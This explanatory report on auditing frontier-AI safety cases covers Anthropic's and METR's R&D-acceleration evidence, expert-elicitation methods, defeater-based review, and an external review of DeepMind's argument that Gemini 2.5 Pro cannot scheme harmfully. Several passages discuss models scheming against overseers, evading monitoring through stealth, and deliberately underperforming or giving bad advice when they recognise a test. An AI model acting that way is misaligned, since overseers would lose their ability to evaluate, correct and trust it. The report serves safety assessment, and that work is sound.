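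The criticism about acceleration exposes a larger gap, because Anthropic's argument dealt mainly with full automation, while its own recommendations in the February report cover models that "fully automate, or otherwise dramatically accelerate" the work of top research teams. Research could move much faster without full automation if, as in METR's example, AI systems did all the engineering, ran every experiment and analysed the results while humans chose the overall direction. On speed, Anthropic offered a "low confidence" estimate that progress had been fairly steady for about a year.

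### Accepting the conclusion and rejecting the argument

METR agreed that the risk from Opus 4.6 was very low, but found that the report's evidence did not establish this. METR relied instead on its own tests of the model and on months of public use without any credible account of the model substantially automating a dangerous field. Anthropic had also shared private material, including examples of the model's mistakes, which helped but was not enough without the outside evidence. With only the original report, METR would probably have disagreed with the rating.

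METR agreed that Opus 4.6 could not fully automate research and that the risk was very low, but it was uncertain whether the first claim was enough to show that the risk was low. A reviewer who recorded only METR's agreement with the conclusion would have missed this weak step in the argument.

Judging the conclusion and its support separately also lets readers ask what the company knew when it acted. The months of public use were a good reason to believe in April that the model was safe in this respect, but they had not yet happened in February, so they could not have justified releasing it. They are also much weaker evidence about the next model, which may have new abilities. The absence of public reports is only moderately reassuring about AI research, because the companies best placed to automate it might keep quiet.

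METR's severity ratings don't fully separate the two judgments. An issue counts as critical only if it changes METR's view of the conclusion, and METR already had other reasons to accept the conclusion. METR acknowledges that without outside evidence it would have asked for much more information, and would have rated some issues as critical if Anthropic had not supplied enough. A reader who sees "no critical issues" could therefore think the argument was stronger than METR thought it was. Reviewers could prevent this by rating each issue twice, first as if the report were the only evidence and then in light of everything they know.

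Other reviewers also accepted Anthropic's conclusions but had reservations about the support for them. In March, METR (2026) agreed with Anthropic's rating of sabotage risk from Opus 4.6 but found several supporting claims weak, and said it would have been less confident without the weeks of public use. Greenblatt agreed with Anthropic's threshold findings for Opus 4.5 but would have been much less sure from the system card alone. These reviewers may all have been right about the models, but each had to supply part of the support themselves.

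### From 16 opinions to one officer's judgment

Anthropic repeated the survey for Claude Mythos Preview in April 2026, this time with 18 people. One thought the model could already replace an entry-level researcher, and four thought it had a 50% chance of doing so after three months of improvements. Those answers resemble the first answers for Opus 4.6. Anthropic suspected that the numbers would fall if it talked to the respondents, as they had before, but it did not hold those conversations. It judged the results consistent with the model being unable to replace an entry-level researcher.

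By then the survey mattered less. Anthropic had adopted its current threshold, and replacing one junior employee would no longer be enough to cross it. The main evidence was now the company's daily experience of using the model. Anthropic found that Mythos Preview was not close to replacing its researchers. It described this finding as a qualitative judgment by the Responsible Scaling Officer, based on talking to employees and observing their work, and conceded that the basis for this judgment was "inherently difficult" to make clear to others.

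An officer who sees work across the company may well understand the model better than 16 people answering one question. But outsiders could at least count the survey's answers and criticise its wording. Anthropic tried to make up for losing that check by publishing examples of the model's failures. In one, the user kept finding factual errors in a technical tutorial the model had written, even after asking it to check its facts. In another, the model ran about 160 further experiments, many on identical code, to try to get a lucky measurement. Staff chose these examples to illustrate known weaknesses, so the examples can't show how often the model fails or whether it would still be useful enough to transform research.

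Anthropic also considered acceleration without full automation unlikely unless a model could replace many senior researchers or had extreme abilities in a few core areas, and it expected staff to notice such abilities. That is at least an argument for the step METR had questioned, though it depends on another judgment about what staff would notice.

### Measuring acceleration

For Mythos Preview, Anthropic introduced a measure of how fast its models were improving. Anthropic combined results from hundreds of benchmarks into one capability score per model, fitted one line to the earlier scores and another to the later ones, and divided the later slope by the earlier one. The ratio was between 1.86 and 4.3, depending on which model marked the turning point. Progress had apparently accelerated, perhaps by more than the doubling in Anthropic's threshold, but the measure couldn't show whether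 automation caused the acceleration.

Anthropic offered several reasons to think AI was not behind the improvements. It interviewed the people who made them, who credited human research done without much help from AI. The company called these interviews its most direct evidence and the evidence it could least substantiate in public. It also pointed out that earlier models would have caused any acceleration that led to Mythos Preview, since the new model had not yet contributed to a successor.

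A further argument started from another staff survey, in which people estimated that the model made them about four times as productive as they would be without AI. Anthropic reasoned that progress would speed up by much less than that, partly because researchers also need computing power to test their ideas. A simple way to express this is

$$\text{speedup in progress} = u^{\varepsilon}$$

where $u$ is the productivity gain and $\varepsilon$ measures how strongly progress responds to it. Anthropic estimated that doubling the pace would take a productivity gain roughly ten times larger, or about 40-fold. In this formula, that implies

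$$\varepsilon = \frac{\ln 2}{\ln 40} \approx 0.19$$

A fourfold gain would then make progress only about 1.3 times as fast. If $\varepsilon$ were 0.5, the same gain would double the pace. An auditor should therefore ask for Anthropic's estimate of $\varepsilon$ and the range it considers plausible. METR's doubts about surveys also apply to the fourfold figure.

Anthropic had also investigated several early claims that Mythos Preview had made a major research contribution on its own, and found that each contribution was smaller than it first seemed or different from it. The company acknowledged that focusing on positive claims created a selection effect. As with the follow-up to the first survey, checking could lower the estimate of what the model had done but was unlikely to raise it.

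In July, Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Claude Opus 5 relied on daily use and measures of acceleration. The model scored 162.1 on the capability index and Mythos 5 scored 161.3, which is well within the margin of error. Anthropic's internal measures suggested that AI was speeding up its work meaningfully but had not caused a sustained doubling in the pace of progress. Most of the gain was in engineering rather than research judgment. The company publishes only some of these measures, citing competition, so outsiders have to trust its interpretation of the rest.

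### Model 2 and the August report

The August risk report added CoBench, a test that is closer to researchers' actual work. According to Mowshowitz, it measures how often a model can find the underlying cause of problems that Anthropic had already solved. Mythos 5 scored 50.3%, and the unreleased Model 2 scored 62.8%. Anthropic thinks a model that could fully replace its research staff would score about 85%.

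CoBench improves on the survey because staff already know the answers to the problems. It still covers only one part of research, and someone had to choose the 85% threshold. Another improvement as large as the one from Mythos 5 to Model 2 would raise the score to about 75%, and two would raise it above 85%. Anthropic also removed problems that Mythos Preview could solve reliably, so the scores understate how many of the company's past problems these models can solve.

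The new measures also give different results for Model 2. It scored 12.5 percentage points higher than Mythos 5 on CoBench but only 1.5 points higher on the general capability index, a gap Mowshowitz equates with about a month of progress. He suspects that the index underrates Model 2 because Anthropic built the model for internal work and did not give it a wide range of other skills. If he is right, CoBench deserves more weight for this threshold, even though the index draws on far more tests.

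Anthropic now also examines other fields directly, including robotics, biotechnology, energy and semiconductors. This partly answers METR's criticism of using AI research as a proxy for them. The evidence is thin, since the estimate that AI had sped up robotics research by 10% came from one interviewee. Mowshowitz expects other fields to lag behind AI research, which would support Anthropic's proxy, but that is also a prediction.

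Anthropic concluded that AI had not doubled the pace of its progress, though SiliconANGLE's *Anthropic details unreleased Model 2, new alignment concerns* (2026) reports that the company was less confident of this than before. Axios adds that Anthropic saw signs of acceleration in its models' ability to automate research. According to Mowshowitz, the August report describes a doubling as a possible early warning of a far more extreme acceleration, in which a year's progress could equal at least a thousandfold increase in computing power. An early warning is most useful before the evidence is conclusive, so waiting for a sustained doubling that staff can attribute to AI could make this one late.

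Months of public use were part of the evidence that reassured METR about Opus 4.6. Outsiders will lack that evidence for Model 2, which Anthropic's staff use heavily but the company does not plan to release. To check the finding for such a model, reviewers will need access to the model itself or to Anthropic's internal records.

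## Eliciting and testing expert judgment

Anthropic's survey of 16 employees revealed little, partly because its lowest answer option was "under 50%". Fields that have relied on experts for longer, such as nuclear safety, have developed better ways to obtain their estimates. A structured procedure for doing this is called *elicitation*, and an auditor who knows the usual steps can check which of them a developer skipped.

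### From an opinion to an estimate

Suppose a specialist tells the invented developer that very few novices would ever try to build a biological weapon. The developer needs a number for its formula, and "very few" could mean two or 200. A better question would be how many people with no training in biology will face charges next year, in a named list of countries, for trying to make such a weapon. This question is *resolvable*, meaning that someone can later find the answer without arguing over what the question meant. The count would leave out people the police never catch, so the developer would need a second estimate for them.

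The specialist should also write down the reasons for the estimate. If it comes from counting past arrests, a reviewer can object that those people had no AI to help them. When several specialists take part, each should answer before hearing from the others. Otherwise four people may stay close to the number the most senior one gave first, and their agreement adds almost no evidence. After answering separately, they can discuss the evidence under a facilitator who keeps the senior person from dominating, and answer again.

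The last requirement is a check on past accuracy. An expert is well calibrated if things they call 80% likely happen about 80% of the time. A specialist whose accuracy has never been checked may still be right about the novices, but the developer has no evidence of how much to trust the estimate.

### Delphi and IDEA

Researchers at RAND developed the Delphi method in the 1950s. A facilitator gives every expert the same briefing, and each sends back an estimate with reasons. The facilitator circulates an anonymous summary that includes the arguments for unusually high and low answers. The experts then revise their estimates, and the process repeats until the answers settle. Three rounds typically take three to four months, according to *Scalable Delphi* (Lorenz and Fritz, 2026).

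In an early application of the Delphi method, which Norman Dalkey and Olaf Helmer published in 1963, seven experts estimated how many atomic bombs it would take to cut American munitions production by a set amount. The highest answer was about 100 times the lowest at first, but only about twice the lowest by the end. Nobody ever learned the true answer, so the experts may have learned from each other or only drifted towards the middle.

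Questions with known answers provide better evidence. Gene Rowe and George Wright reviewed the experiments in 1999 and found that Delphi panels beat simple averages of independent answers in 12 studies, lost in two and tied in two. They found no consistent evidence that Delphi beats other structured methods.

The IDEA protocol is a modified Delphi that researchers, including Anca Hanea, Mark Burgman and Victoria Hemming, developed and tested in the 2010s. Its name stands for its four steps:

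1. **Investigate.** Each expert studies the evidence and privately gives a lowest plausible value, a highest plausible value, a best guess, and their confidence that the truth lies between the two extremes.
2. **Discuss.** The experts see each other's answers and talk through what the question means and what evidence they have.
3. **Estimate.** Each expert privately answers again.
4. **Aggregate.** An analyst combines the second answers mathematically, usually by averaging them.

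Asking for the extremes and for a confidence level is meant to reduce overconfidence. The analyst then stretches or shrinks the ranges to a common confidence level, because an expert who is 60% sure of "5 to 50 novices" is less certain than one who is 90% sure of the same range. IDEA also doesn't require the experts to agree, which removes one source of pressure to conform.

### Cooke's classical model

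A simple average of experts' estimates gives a careless expert as much influence as a careful one. In *Experts in Uncertainty* (1991), the mathematician Roger Cooke proposed weighting experts by how well they answer *seed questions*, questions from their own field whose answers the analyst knows but the experts don't.

For each question, an expert gives three values. The truth should have a 5% chance of falling below the low value, a 50% chance of falling below the middle one, and a 5% chance of exceeding the high one. These values divide the possible answers into four intervals. Over many questions, the truth should fall in them 5%, 45%, 45% and 5% of the time. The *calibration score* is the probability that a perfectly calibrated expert would do at least this badly through bad luck:

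$$C = P\left(\chi^2_3 \geq 2N \sum_{i=1}^{4} s_i \ln \frac{s_i}{p_i}\right)$$

Here $N$ is the number of seed questions, $p_i$ is the share of answers that should fall in interval $i$, $s_i$ is the share that did, and $\chi^2_3$ is a standard statistical distribution. The *information score* $I$ measures how narrow the expert's ranges are compared with a broad background range. The expert's weight is the product of the two scores:

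$$w = C \times I$$

Suppose two experts each answer 20 seed questions for the invented developer. Expert B gives much narrower ranges than Expert A, but the true answer falls outside B's ranges eight times instead of the expected two.

| | Expert A | Expert B |
|---|---|---|
| True answers in the four intervals (ideally 1, 9, 9, 1) | 1, 8, 10, 1 | 4, 6, 6, 4 |
| Calibration score | 0.97 | 0.006 |
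| Information score | 1.0 | 2.0 |
| Calibration × information | 0.97 | 0.012 |
| Share of the total weight | 99% | 1% |

The developer's risk estimate exceeds its limit if more than 40 novices try each year. Expert A puts the chance of that at 30% and Expert B at 2%. A simple average gives 16%, but Cooke's weights give almost 30%. Analysts usually also set a minimum calibration score, which would probably exclude Expert B.

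A few answers can change the weights substantially. If Expert B's ranges had missed the true value four times instead of eight, with two misses on each side, the expert's calibration score would have been 0.62. Expert B would have received 56% of the weight, and the combined estimate would have dropped to about 14%.

That sensitivity is behind the main dispute about the method. In 2008, Cooke and Louis Goossens published results from 45 studies in which performance weights usually did better than equal weights. But they had scored the weights on the same seed questions they used to set them. Robert Clemen tested 14 of the studies by setting the weights without one question and then using them to predict its answer. He found no significant advantage for performance weights. Cooke objected that this test is unfair to his method, because removing a question that an expert got badly wrong raises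 that expert's weight in predicting the answer to that question.

In 2017, Abigail Colson and Cooke examined 33 newer studies, using 80% of the seed questions to set the weights and the rest to test them. Performance weighting scored higher than equal weighting in 26 of the studies on a measure that multiplies calibration by information. Its scores were higher because its ranges were much narrower, even though its calibration on the test questions was worse. This combination is a serious drawback for a catastrophic risk, because a range that is too narrow can exclude dangerous outcomes.

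An auditor can ask to see the result under both kinds of weights. A 2019 study of rising sea levels used Cooke's method with 22 experts on ice sheets. According to Lorenz and Fritz's comparison, the two sets of weights gave similar middle estimates for 2050 under high warming. When the results are this close, the choice of weights hardly matters. If the two results fall on opposite sides of a limit, as they easily could in the invented case, the conclusion depends on a judgment about which weights to use.

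### The nuclear precedents

The US Nuclear Regulatory Commission used expert panels for NUREG-1150, its 1990 study of severe accident risks at five nuclear plants. Reviewers had criticised the use of expert judgment in a 1987 draft, so the commission adopted a more formal procedure for the final version. Specialists received training in probability, discussed the evidence together, and then gave their estimates in separate interviews. Analysts combined the answers with equal weights and had to document each expert's estimates and reasoning. The experts then checked this record. Later readers could therefore see how far the experts disagreed and why, which they could not have learned from the averages alone.

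In the 1980s, Lawrence Livermore National Laboratory and the Electric Power Research Institute both used experts to estimate earthquake hazards at nuclear sites in the eastern United States, and their results differed greatly. The Senior Seismic Hazard Analysis Committee (SSHAC) reported in 1997 that many of the differences came from the studies' procedures rather than the science. In the Livermore study, for instance, one expert's model of ground shaking had a very large effect on the average.

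The committee's solution, now known as the SSHAC process, separates people who argue for a particular model from those who evaluate all the models. The evaluators must represent the range of views that well-informed specialists would hold, instead of promoting their own. Peer reviewers follow the larger studies from the start, when the team can still correct mistakes. The final report must document the data and models the team considered, explain why it included or rejected them, and justify each model's weight.

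The SSHAC process relies on argument and review to expose bad estimates, whereas Cooke's method relies on experts' measured performance on seed questions. A developer with a few months to spare could use both. NUREG-1150 and SSHAC took too much effort for any developer to repeat for every model, but writing down each expert's estimate and reasons takes little.

### Expert panels in AI risk models

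SaferAI has built some of the most detailed AI risk models that use elicitation. In the pilot study *Mapping AI Benchmark Data to Quantitative Risk Estimates Through Expert Elicitation*, Murray, Papadatos and colleagues (2025) asked experts how much a language model would help a criminal group create malware for an attack on a large company. They told the experts that the group had a 25% chance of success without AI. The experts then looked at five hacking exercises of increasing difficulty and, for each one, estimated the group's chance of success if that exercise were the hardest the model could solve.

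The researchers invited 20 people, of whom 11 accepted and seven finished. They removed answers from two who had misunderstood the question, which left five people's estimates for the harder exercises. The experts thought the AI models of the time would raise the chance of success to between 30% and 35%. For a model that could solve the hardest exercises, their estimates ranged from 40% to 65%.

Much of that spread came from a split between two discussion groups. Members of one group thought a model able to solve hard technical problems would greatly help criminals with limited skills. The other group thought such exercises were too tidy to reveal much about real malware. On the fourth exercise, the first group's answers ranged from 40% to 60% before discussion and from 55% to 60% afterwards. A reviewer who saw only that group would have seen near-agreement on a high number and missed that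 the other group was agreeing on a lower one.

The discussion helped clear up misunderstandings. In the easiest exercise, one participant first answered 75%, while everyone else answered between 25% and 35%, and then changed the answer to 30%. Participants also asked how good the company's defences were and how much time the criminals had, which showed that the question was harder to resolve than it looked.

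SaferAI later built nine models of cyberattacks, described in *Toward Quantitative Modeling of Cybersecurity Risks Due to AI Misuse* (Murray, Quarks and colleagues, 2025). Of the 43 experts approached for this larger study, nine took part. Each gave 50 estimates for a model of ransomware attacks on smaller companies, then revised them after a workshop. The experts disagreed much more about quantities, such as the number of attackers, than about probabilities. One expert's figure was only a third of the baseline supplied, perhaps because the expert had overlooked that baseline.

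The researchers also checked whether experts gave wider ranges when their best guesses were far from the group's average. The correlation was 0.8 for one expert and 0.08 for another, so some outliers seemed aware that they might be wrong and others did not. This tests consistency rather than calibration, because the whole group could be wrong. The study included no seed questions, and the researchers advise against using its exact numbers for decisions.

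### Language models as the experts

Nine human experts could cover only one of SaferAI's nine attack models, so the researchers used a language model to simulate experts for the other eight. One human expert checked the simulated answers for implausible values. On the attack model that both groups covered, the simulated experts' probability estimates were within 6% of the humans' on average, but their estimates of quantities were up to 70% lower. The humans expected a much larger increase in total risk than the simulated experts did, sometimes more than ten times as large.

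Barrett and colleagues had earlier run a Delphi process entirely with language models. They created 50 simulated experts from one small model, GPT-4o-mini, and gave them 40 roles, such as macroeconomist. After each round, each simulated expert received a summary of everyone's answers. The process ended when the standard deviation of the answers fell below ten percentage points, or after five rounds. The final average gave more weight to experts whose answers had changed less.

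To validate the method, the researchers tested it on 100 yes-or-no questions from Metaculus, a forecasting website. The questions were posted after the model's training data ended and had been resolved by the time of the test. The simulated panel had a better calibration score than the website's human forecasters and gave less extreme probabilities. But good calibration alone is a weak test. If half the questions turn out "yes", a forecaster who always answers 50% is perfectly calibrated, even though the forecasts don't show which outcomes are more likely. Cooke's information score is meant to penalise such uninformative forecasts.

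Barrett and colleagues then used the panel to assess doubts about a safety case for cyberattacks. Over ten runs, its estimates of the chance that cyber risks may outpace monitoring averaged 71%, with a standard deviation of six points. The researchers consider this reproducibility an advantage over human experts, and it lets a reviewer repeat the procedure. But the estimates could be consistently wrong, because all 50 simulated experts came from the same model and would tend to share its mistakes. Running them again is unlikely to reveal such an error.

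Giving more weight to steady answers doesn't solve this problem, because a simulated expert can repeat a wrong answer in every round. The validation used Metaculus questions, which have a deadline and rules for deciding the answer. The application used statements such as "cyber risks may outpace monitoring", which has neither, so nobody could score the 71%.

Lorenz and Fritz tested language-model panels more thoroughly. Their panels predicted how often AI agents would succeed on three sets of cybersecurity tasks, given the results of other agents. For the two leading models they tried, the average error was 4.5 to 6.1 percentage points, compared with 12 to 20 points for guessing the average of the other results. The panels' ranges were much less reliable and contained the true success rate only 39% to 80% of the time.

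The simulated experts were also not very independent. After one round of feedback, different personas on the same model differed by only 0.5 points on average, while the same persona on different models differed by 4.4 points. Consulting five personas on one model is therefore closer to consulting one expert than five. On each of two models, four of the five personas misread a question about ransom payments in the same way. The researchers found the error by reading the recorded reasons and mostly fixed it by making the question clearer.

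### How well people judge AI's effect on their own work

Elicitation can't help much if the experts are poor judges of the subject, which was one of METR's worries about Anthropic's staff survey.

METR based that worry on a randomised trial by Becker, Rush and colleagues (2025), in *Measuring the Impact of Early-2025 AI on Experienced Open-Source Developer Productivity*. Sixteen experienced programmers did 246 tasks on software projects they had worked on for an average of five years. A simulated coin flip decided whether they could use AI for each task. The programmers predicted that AI would cut their time by 24%, and afterwards believed it had cut their time by 20%, but they took 19% longer with AI than without it. Specialists in economics and machine learning were even further off, predicting cuts of 39% and 38% respectively.

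The tools in that trial are long out of date, so the slowdown result no longer applies. The programmers' mistake is still relevant because they misjudged work they had just done themselves by about 39 percentage points.

When METR (2026) tried to repeat the experiment with newer tools, the method began to fail. Ten of the original programmers now took 18% less time with AI, and 47 new ones took 4% less, but both results were consistent with a small slowdown. Some programmers refused to take part because they didn't want to work without AI. Of those who took part, 30% to 50% said they had held back tasks they didn't want to do without AI. The experiment therefore missed many of the cases where AI helped most, and METR thinks the true speedup was probably larger.

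METR (2026) also surveyed 349 technical workers between February and April 2026. The median respondent reported that AI made them three times as fast but made their work only 1.4 to 2 times as valuable, depending on the question's wording. Someone might use AI to build a chart in an hour that would otherwise have taken a week, even though they would never have spent that long on it. Answers about speed can therefore greatly overstate progress.

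Even the lower figures may be unreliable. Only about 2% of the people METR emailed responded, and those who did may have had unusually strong views. METR's own staff reported the smallest gains of any group, perhaps because they knew about the earlier trial, although they might also have overcorrected. Seven people reported at least a tenfold increase in value on two or more questions. METR could inspect the work of two of them, and concluded that both had overstated the increase. METR recommends that AI companies ask about value instead of speed, and ask managers or productivity researchers rather than the people doing the work.

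Records of actual work can help, but they also need interpretation. METR (2026) used transcripts of seven of its staff working with a coding agent to estimate time savings of 1.5 to 13 times on the tasks where they used it. METR treats this as a rough upper limit because people choose which tasks to give the agent.

A newer experiment, METR's *Measuring AI Uplift on a Fixed Research Task* (2026), avoided asking anyone to work without AI. Participants had eight hours to make the same piece of software run faster, using either Claude Fable 5 or the older Claude Opus 4.6. Those with Fable 5 needed about 4.4 hours to match what the others achieved in eight, a 1.8-fold speedup. Because everyone did the same task, nobody could withhold tasks that suited AI. However, the experiment compared two models on a single task and didn't measure how much either one helps compared with no AI.

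Before publishing that experiment, METR also spent 11 weeks between August and October 2026 examining Anthropic, using internal data, staff surveys and about 15 interviews. It estimated that Anthropic was improving its models on well-defined tasks at about twice the previous pace (Lorica, 2026, *AI Is Speeding Up the Teams Building AI*). The estimate ranged from 1.1 to 2.9 times depending on the method of analysis, and fell to 1.4 when METR included other companies' models. METR tentatively attributed about 80% of the current acceleration to AI. According to its *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026), much of the evidence that Anthropic redacted had several plausible interpretations, and researchers at both organisations were very uncertain how to combine it. METR's conclusions therefore still depended on judgment, even though better data had narrowed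 the range of plausible answers.

### Testing experts on questions near the catastrophe

Nobody has a track record of predicting AI catastrophes, so an auditor can only test experts on related questions. Before its next trial, for example, the invented developer could ask its specialists how many of the 20 novices given the model will write a workable protocol. Companies could also ask staff to predict the results of experiments like METR's before anyone sees them.

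Even a long series of correct forecasts is weak evidence about very small probabilities. Suppose an expert gives each of 100 independent disasters a one in 1,000 chance of happening, and none happens. If the true chance were ten times higher, the probability of seeing no disasters would still be

$$0.99^{100} \approx 0.37$$

The expert could therefore be wrong by a factor of ten and still have a perfect record more than a third of the time.

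Seed questions with less extreme answers are more informative, but someone has to judge whether skill on them carries over to the risk estimates. A virologist who predicts the protocol trial well has shown that they understand what novices can do in a day. Estimating how many people will attempt an attack takes knowledge of criminals and terrorists, which the trial question doesn't test. SaferAI's experts disagreed most about quantities of this kind, and Lorenz and Fritz found that human and simulated panels diverged most on open-ended counts and distant forecasts. A developer that tests its experts only on short-term probabilities therefore leaves untested the kinds of estimates that are likely to be weakest. It should explain why it expects their skill to transfer, and a reviewer should treat that explanation as another claim on the map.

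## Challenging a safety case with doubts and counter-arguments

After mapping a safety case and testing its estimates, a reviewer can look for flaws in it. The developer is badly placed to find them, because people who believe a system is safe tend to look for evidence that they are right. Safety engineers therefore write down defeaters, which are specific reasons for doubt, and expect someone to answer each one. For *How do practitioners gain confidence in assurance cases?* (2024), Diemert, Shortt and Weber interviewed 19 people who work on safety cases and similar arguments. Peer review and defeaters were among the interviewees' most common methods for gaining confidence in these arguments, and they preferred such methods to numerical ones.

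### Three kinds of defeater

In *Eliminative Induction*, Goodenough, Weinstock and Klein classify defeaters by what they attack. A *rebutting* defeater is a reason to think the claim is false. An *undermining* defeater is a reason to distrust the evidence. An *undercutting* defeater is a reason the claim might not follow from the evidence, even if the evidence is sound. Their main example is a medical device whose maker claims, based partly on logs that show no user errors, that its keypad markings are unambiguous. The table adds examples from the invented trial of novices.

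| Kind | Target | Keypad | Trial of novices |
|---|---|---|---|
| Rebutting | The claim | Two nurses read the same symbol differently | A novice outside the trial succeeds with the model's help |
| Undermining | The evidence | The logs are inaccurate | Graders knew which volunteers had used the model |
| Undercutting | The inference | The people who tried the keypad were not typical users | Volunteers had a day, but an attacker might have a year |

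The developer's response depends on the kind of defeater. If two nurses read a symbol differently, the claim is false and the developer has to change the keypad. If the logs are inaccurate, the keypad may be fine, but the developer needs better logs. If the users were unusual, the developer has to test the keypad with other people or make a narrower claim.

In *Defeaters and Eliminative Argumentation In Assurance 2.0* (2024), Bloomfield, Netkachova and Rushby describe what happens after someone raises a doubt, or "defeater", about a safety case. If an investigation confirms the doubt, the developer must change the argument and perhaps the system. If the investigation refutes it, the argument stands, and the developer can keep a record for later readers with the same worry. The refutation may also be open to doubt, so a defeater can have its own defeaters. A developer can also knowingly accept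 a minor defeater as a residual doubt. In their work on confidence, Barrett and colleagues say that a safety case is incomplete until its authors have dismissed or accepted every defeater.

### Eliminative argumentation and counting doubts

Most safety cases give reasons to believe their conclusion. In *eliminative argumentation*, the author instead lists reasons why the conclusion could be false and tries to rule them out one by one. A successful test supports the conclusion only if it removes a particular doubt. The software company BlackBerry QNX asks engineers to argue that their own system is unsafe, according to its paper *Experience with Assurance Case Preparation*. Confirmation bias then helps, because engineers who expect to find faults will look harder for them.

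Goodenough and colleagues measure progress by counting the doubts removed. They break the keypad claim down into six specific doubts:

- The experts reviewed an old version of the design.
- Their review process was deficient.
- The logs are inaccurate.
- There were too few trials to expose every ambiguity.
- The users were not typical.
- The conditions of use were not typical.

In their example, the maker has dealt with the first four, which they write as 4|6 and read as "four out of six". 4|6 is not a probability, so it does not mean the claim is 67% likely to be true.

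Counting answered doubts treats trivial and fatal doubts alike. Suppose two developers each answer nine of ten doubts about their trials of novices. The first has not explained why a volunteer arrived late, and the second has not ruled out that its model recognised the trial as a test and gave bad advice on purpose. Both score 9|10, although the second developer's trial may be worthless. The second developer could also raise its score to 99|100 by adding and answering 90 trivial doubts, without addressing the serious one.

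Goodenough and colleagues care less about the total than about which doubts remain, and a reviewer should too. Gohar, Hunter and colleagues (2026), in *Defeater Cards*, warn that a developer can game an audit if nobody documents how people found and resolved the doubts. They want each doubt recorded with its severity and a rationale.

Engineers also disagree about what answering a doubt achieves. Diemert and colleagues describe one view, that it only returns the argument to where it stood before anyone raised the doubt. On the other view, the search for flaws deserves credit, and confidence should end up higher than before the doubt. The second view seems right when a reviewer already suspected that the argument had some flaw and the search would probably have found it. Answering a doubt that nobody took seriously should change confidence very little.

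### Google DeepMind's argument about Gemini 2.5 Pro

In May 2025, Google DeepMind published a safety case about *scheming*, which means covertly pursuing goals that a model's developers did not intend. The company argued that its model Gemini 2.5 Pro lacked the ability to cause severe harm in this way, which let it avoid the harder question of whether the model had such goals. An outside team published a review of the argument in April 2026. Barrett, Campos Zabala and colleagues (2026), in *Lessons from External Review of DeepMind’s Scheming Inability Safety Case*, set out DeepMind's reasoning, which is roughly this:

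- To cause severe harm, a misaligned model would need both the stealth of a top human and at least basic situational awareness.
- Gemini 2.5 Pro lacks at least one of these abilities.
- Therefore, Gemini 2.5 Pro could not cause severe harm.

*Stealth* is the ability to act without overseers noticing. *Situational awareness* is a model's knowledge of its own circumstances, such as how people are using and monitoring it, and its ability to act on that knowledge.

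The conclusion follows if both premises are true. The second premise is fairly easy to support because the model has to lack only one of the two abilities. If a reader is 80% sure that it lacks stealth and 80% sure that it lacks situational awareness, and the two are independent, the chance that it lacks at least one is 96%, compared with 64% for lacking both. But independence is doubtful, because a model that deliberately did badly could fail both sets of tests.

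Barrett and colleagues recommended that DeepMind show that the model lacks both abilities, because they thought a model with only one might still cause severe harm. Their reason is an objection to the first premise, since if that premise is true, showing that the model lacks one ability is enough. If a model with neither ability could cause severe harm, showing that the model lacks both would not be enough.

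### How the reviewers worked

Six people spent about a day a week on the review for three months, or roughly four person-months in total. Their contact with Google DeepMind was limited. The company clarified what it meant by its main claim before they began, and it had an opportunity to comment on a draft near the end. The team worked in this order:

1. They studied safety cases and the Assurance 2.0 approach.
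2. Each person read DeepMind's paper alone and wrote down any doubts.
3. They examined what the safety case covered and which decision it supported, and checked its structure and logic.
4. They built a model of the system that DeepMind was claiming to be safe.
5. They brainstormed ways the system could cause severe harm and worked out four in detail.
6. In parallel, they weighed the test results, searched for counter-examples and read the literature that DeepMind cited.
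7. They brainstormed possible counter-cases and developed the three most promising.

On the first reading, people found surprisingly many of the problems that the team later analysed, and those with more experience of AI and safety engineering found more of them. The team never fully analysed some of the early doubts. One was that DeepMind treated scheming as something a model either can or cannot do, when a model might be able to do it only partly.

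When the reviewers checked the scope, they found that the main claim was broader than the argument for it. In its diagram, DeepMind claimed that the model "could not cause severe harm even if it was misaligned", but the text is mostly about harm through scheming and uses the weaker phrase "almost certainly incapable". DeepMind seems to have chosen the broad wording deliberately, assuming that human oversight would prevent other kinds of severe harm. It did not define "severe harm" in the paper, so the reviewers used their own definition, which included losses above $1 billion from a single incident. It also did not say whether "internal deployment" meant use within Google DeepMind or by all of Google's roughly 185,000 employees.

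The check on logic produced 20 defeaters, half of which DeepMind had already acknowledged. Two of the 20 are the same problem applied to different tests, so even this careful list would give a misleading count.

For the fourth step, the team drew a system of 11 components, including the language model, its memory, its tools, the monitors and the people who review its work. They concluded that DeepMind's tests examined only the language model. This matters because the other components might give the model information or access that it could not get by itself.

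Two of the four routes to harm do not require a misaligned model. In one, staff come to rely so heavily on AI that they no longer understand their own systems. In the other, an employee gives a model too much access by mistake. DeepMind's argument about scheming addresses neither, although its main claim seems to cover both.

### Tracing two premises to their sources

DeepMind labelled its support for one premise "expert consensus". The premise was that a misaligned model would need at least basic situational awareness to cause severe harm. The reviewers followed the citations to two works, one of which was a 2022 essay by Ajeya Cotra about how a model could learn to deceive the people training it. The essay supports the idea that deliberate scheming takes some situational awareness, but does not establish how much or how to measure it.

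The other was a 2024 paper by Richard Ngo, Lawrence Chan and Sören Mindermann. They explain why situational awareness would help a deceptive model, but also discuss failures that don't require it, such as a model exploiting flaws in how its trainers score it. DeepMind used the first point and left out the second. The omission matters because the main claim, as worded, covers other kinds of harm besides scheming.

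DeepMind also cited works to show that researchers disagree about how much situational awareness a model would need. Barrett and colleagues concluded that the sources together support only the weaker claim that situational awareness comes in degrees and is relevant to safety. The sources don't establish that the "basic" level is the right threshold.

The second premise was that people under ordinary oversight "cannot cause severe harm". DeepMind labelled the support for this "threat modelling and examples", but the reviewers found only a short paragraph, with no formal threat modelling or worked examples. In it, DeepMind stated that companies' oversight has historically stopped all but the most skilled employees from sabotaging or taking over the company, and inferred that an AI under similar oversight would need similar skill to do the same.

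A reviewer grading this support would call it an analogy. It works only if oversight has been that effective, if companies will watch AI systems as closely as they watch employees, and if AI systems resemble employees in the ways that matter. DeepMind challenged the last two assumptions in its list of doubts, acknowledging that companies might save money by overseeing AI less closely and that AI can act much faster than people.

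The reviewers also looked for cases in which people under ordinary oversight had caused severe harm. On July 19, 2024, the security company CrowdStrike released a faulty update that crashed about 8.5 million Windows computers and caused an estimated $2 billion or more in losses in Britain alone. On August 1, 2012, the trading firm Knight Capital deployed faulty code that sent more than four million orders to the market in 45 minutes and lost the firm over $460 million. In both cases, the harm came through a privileged route that ordinary controls failed to protect, and it did not require exceptional stealth.

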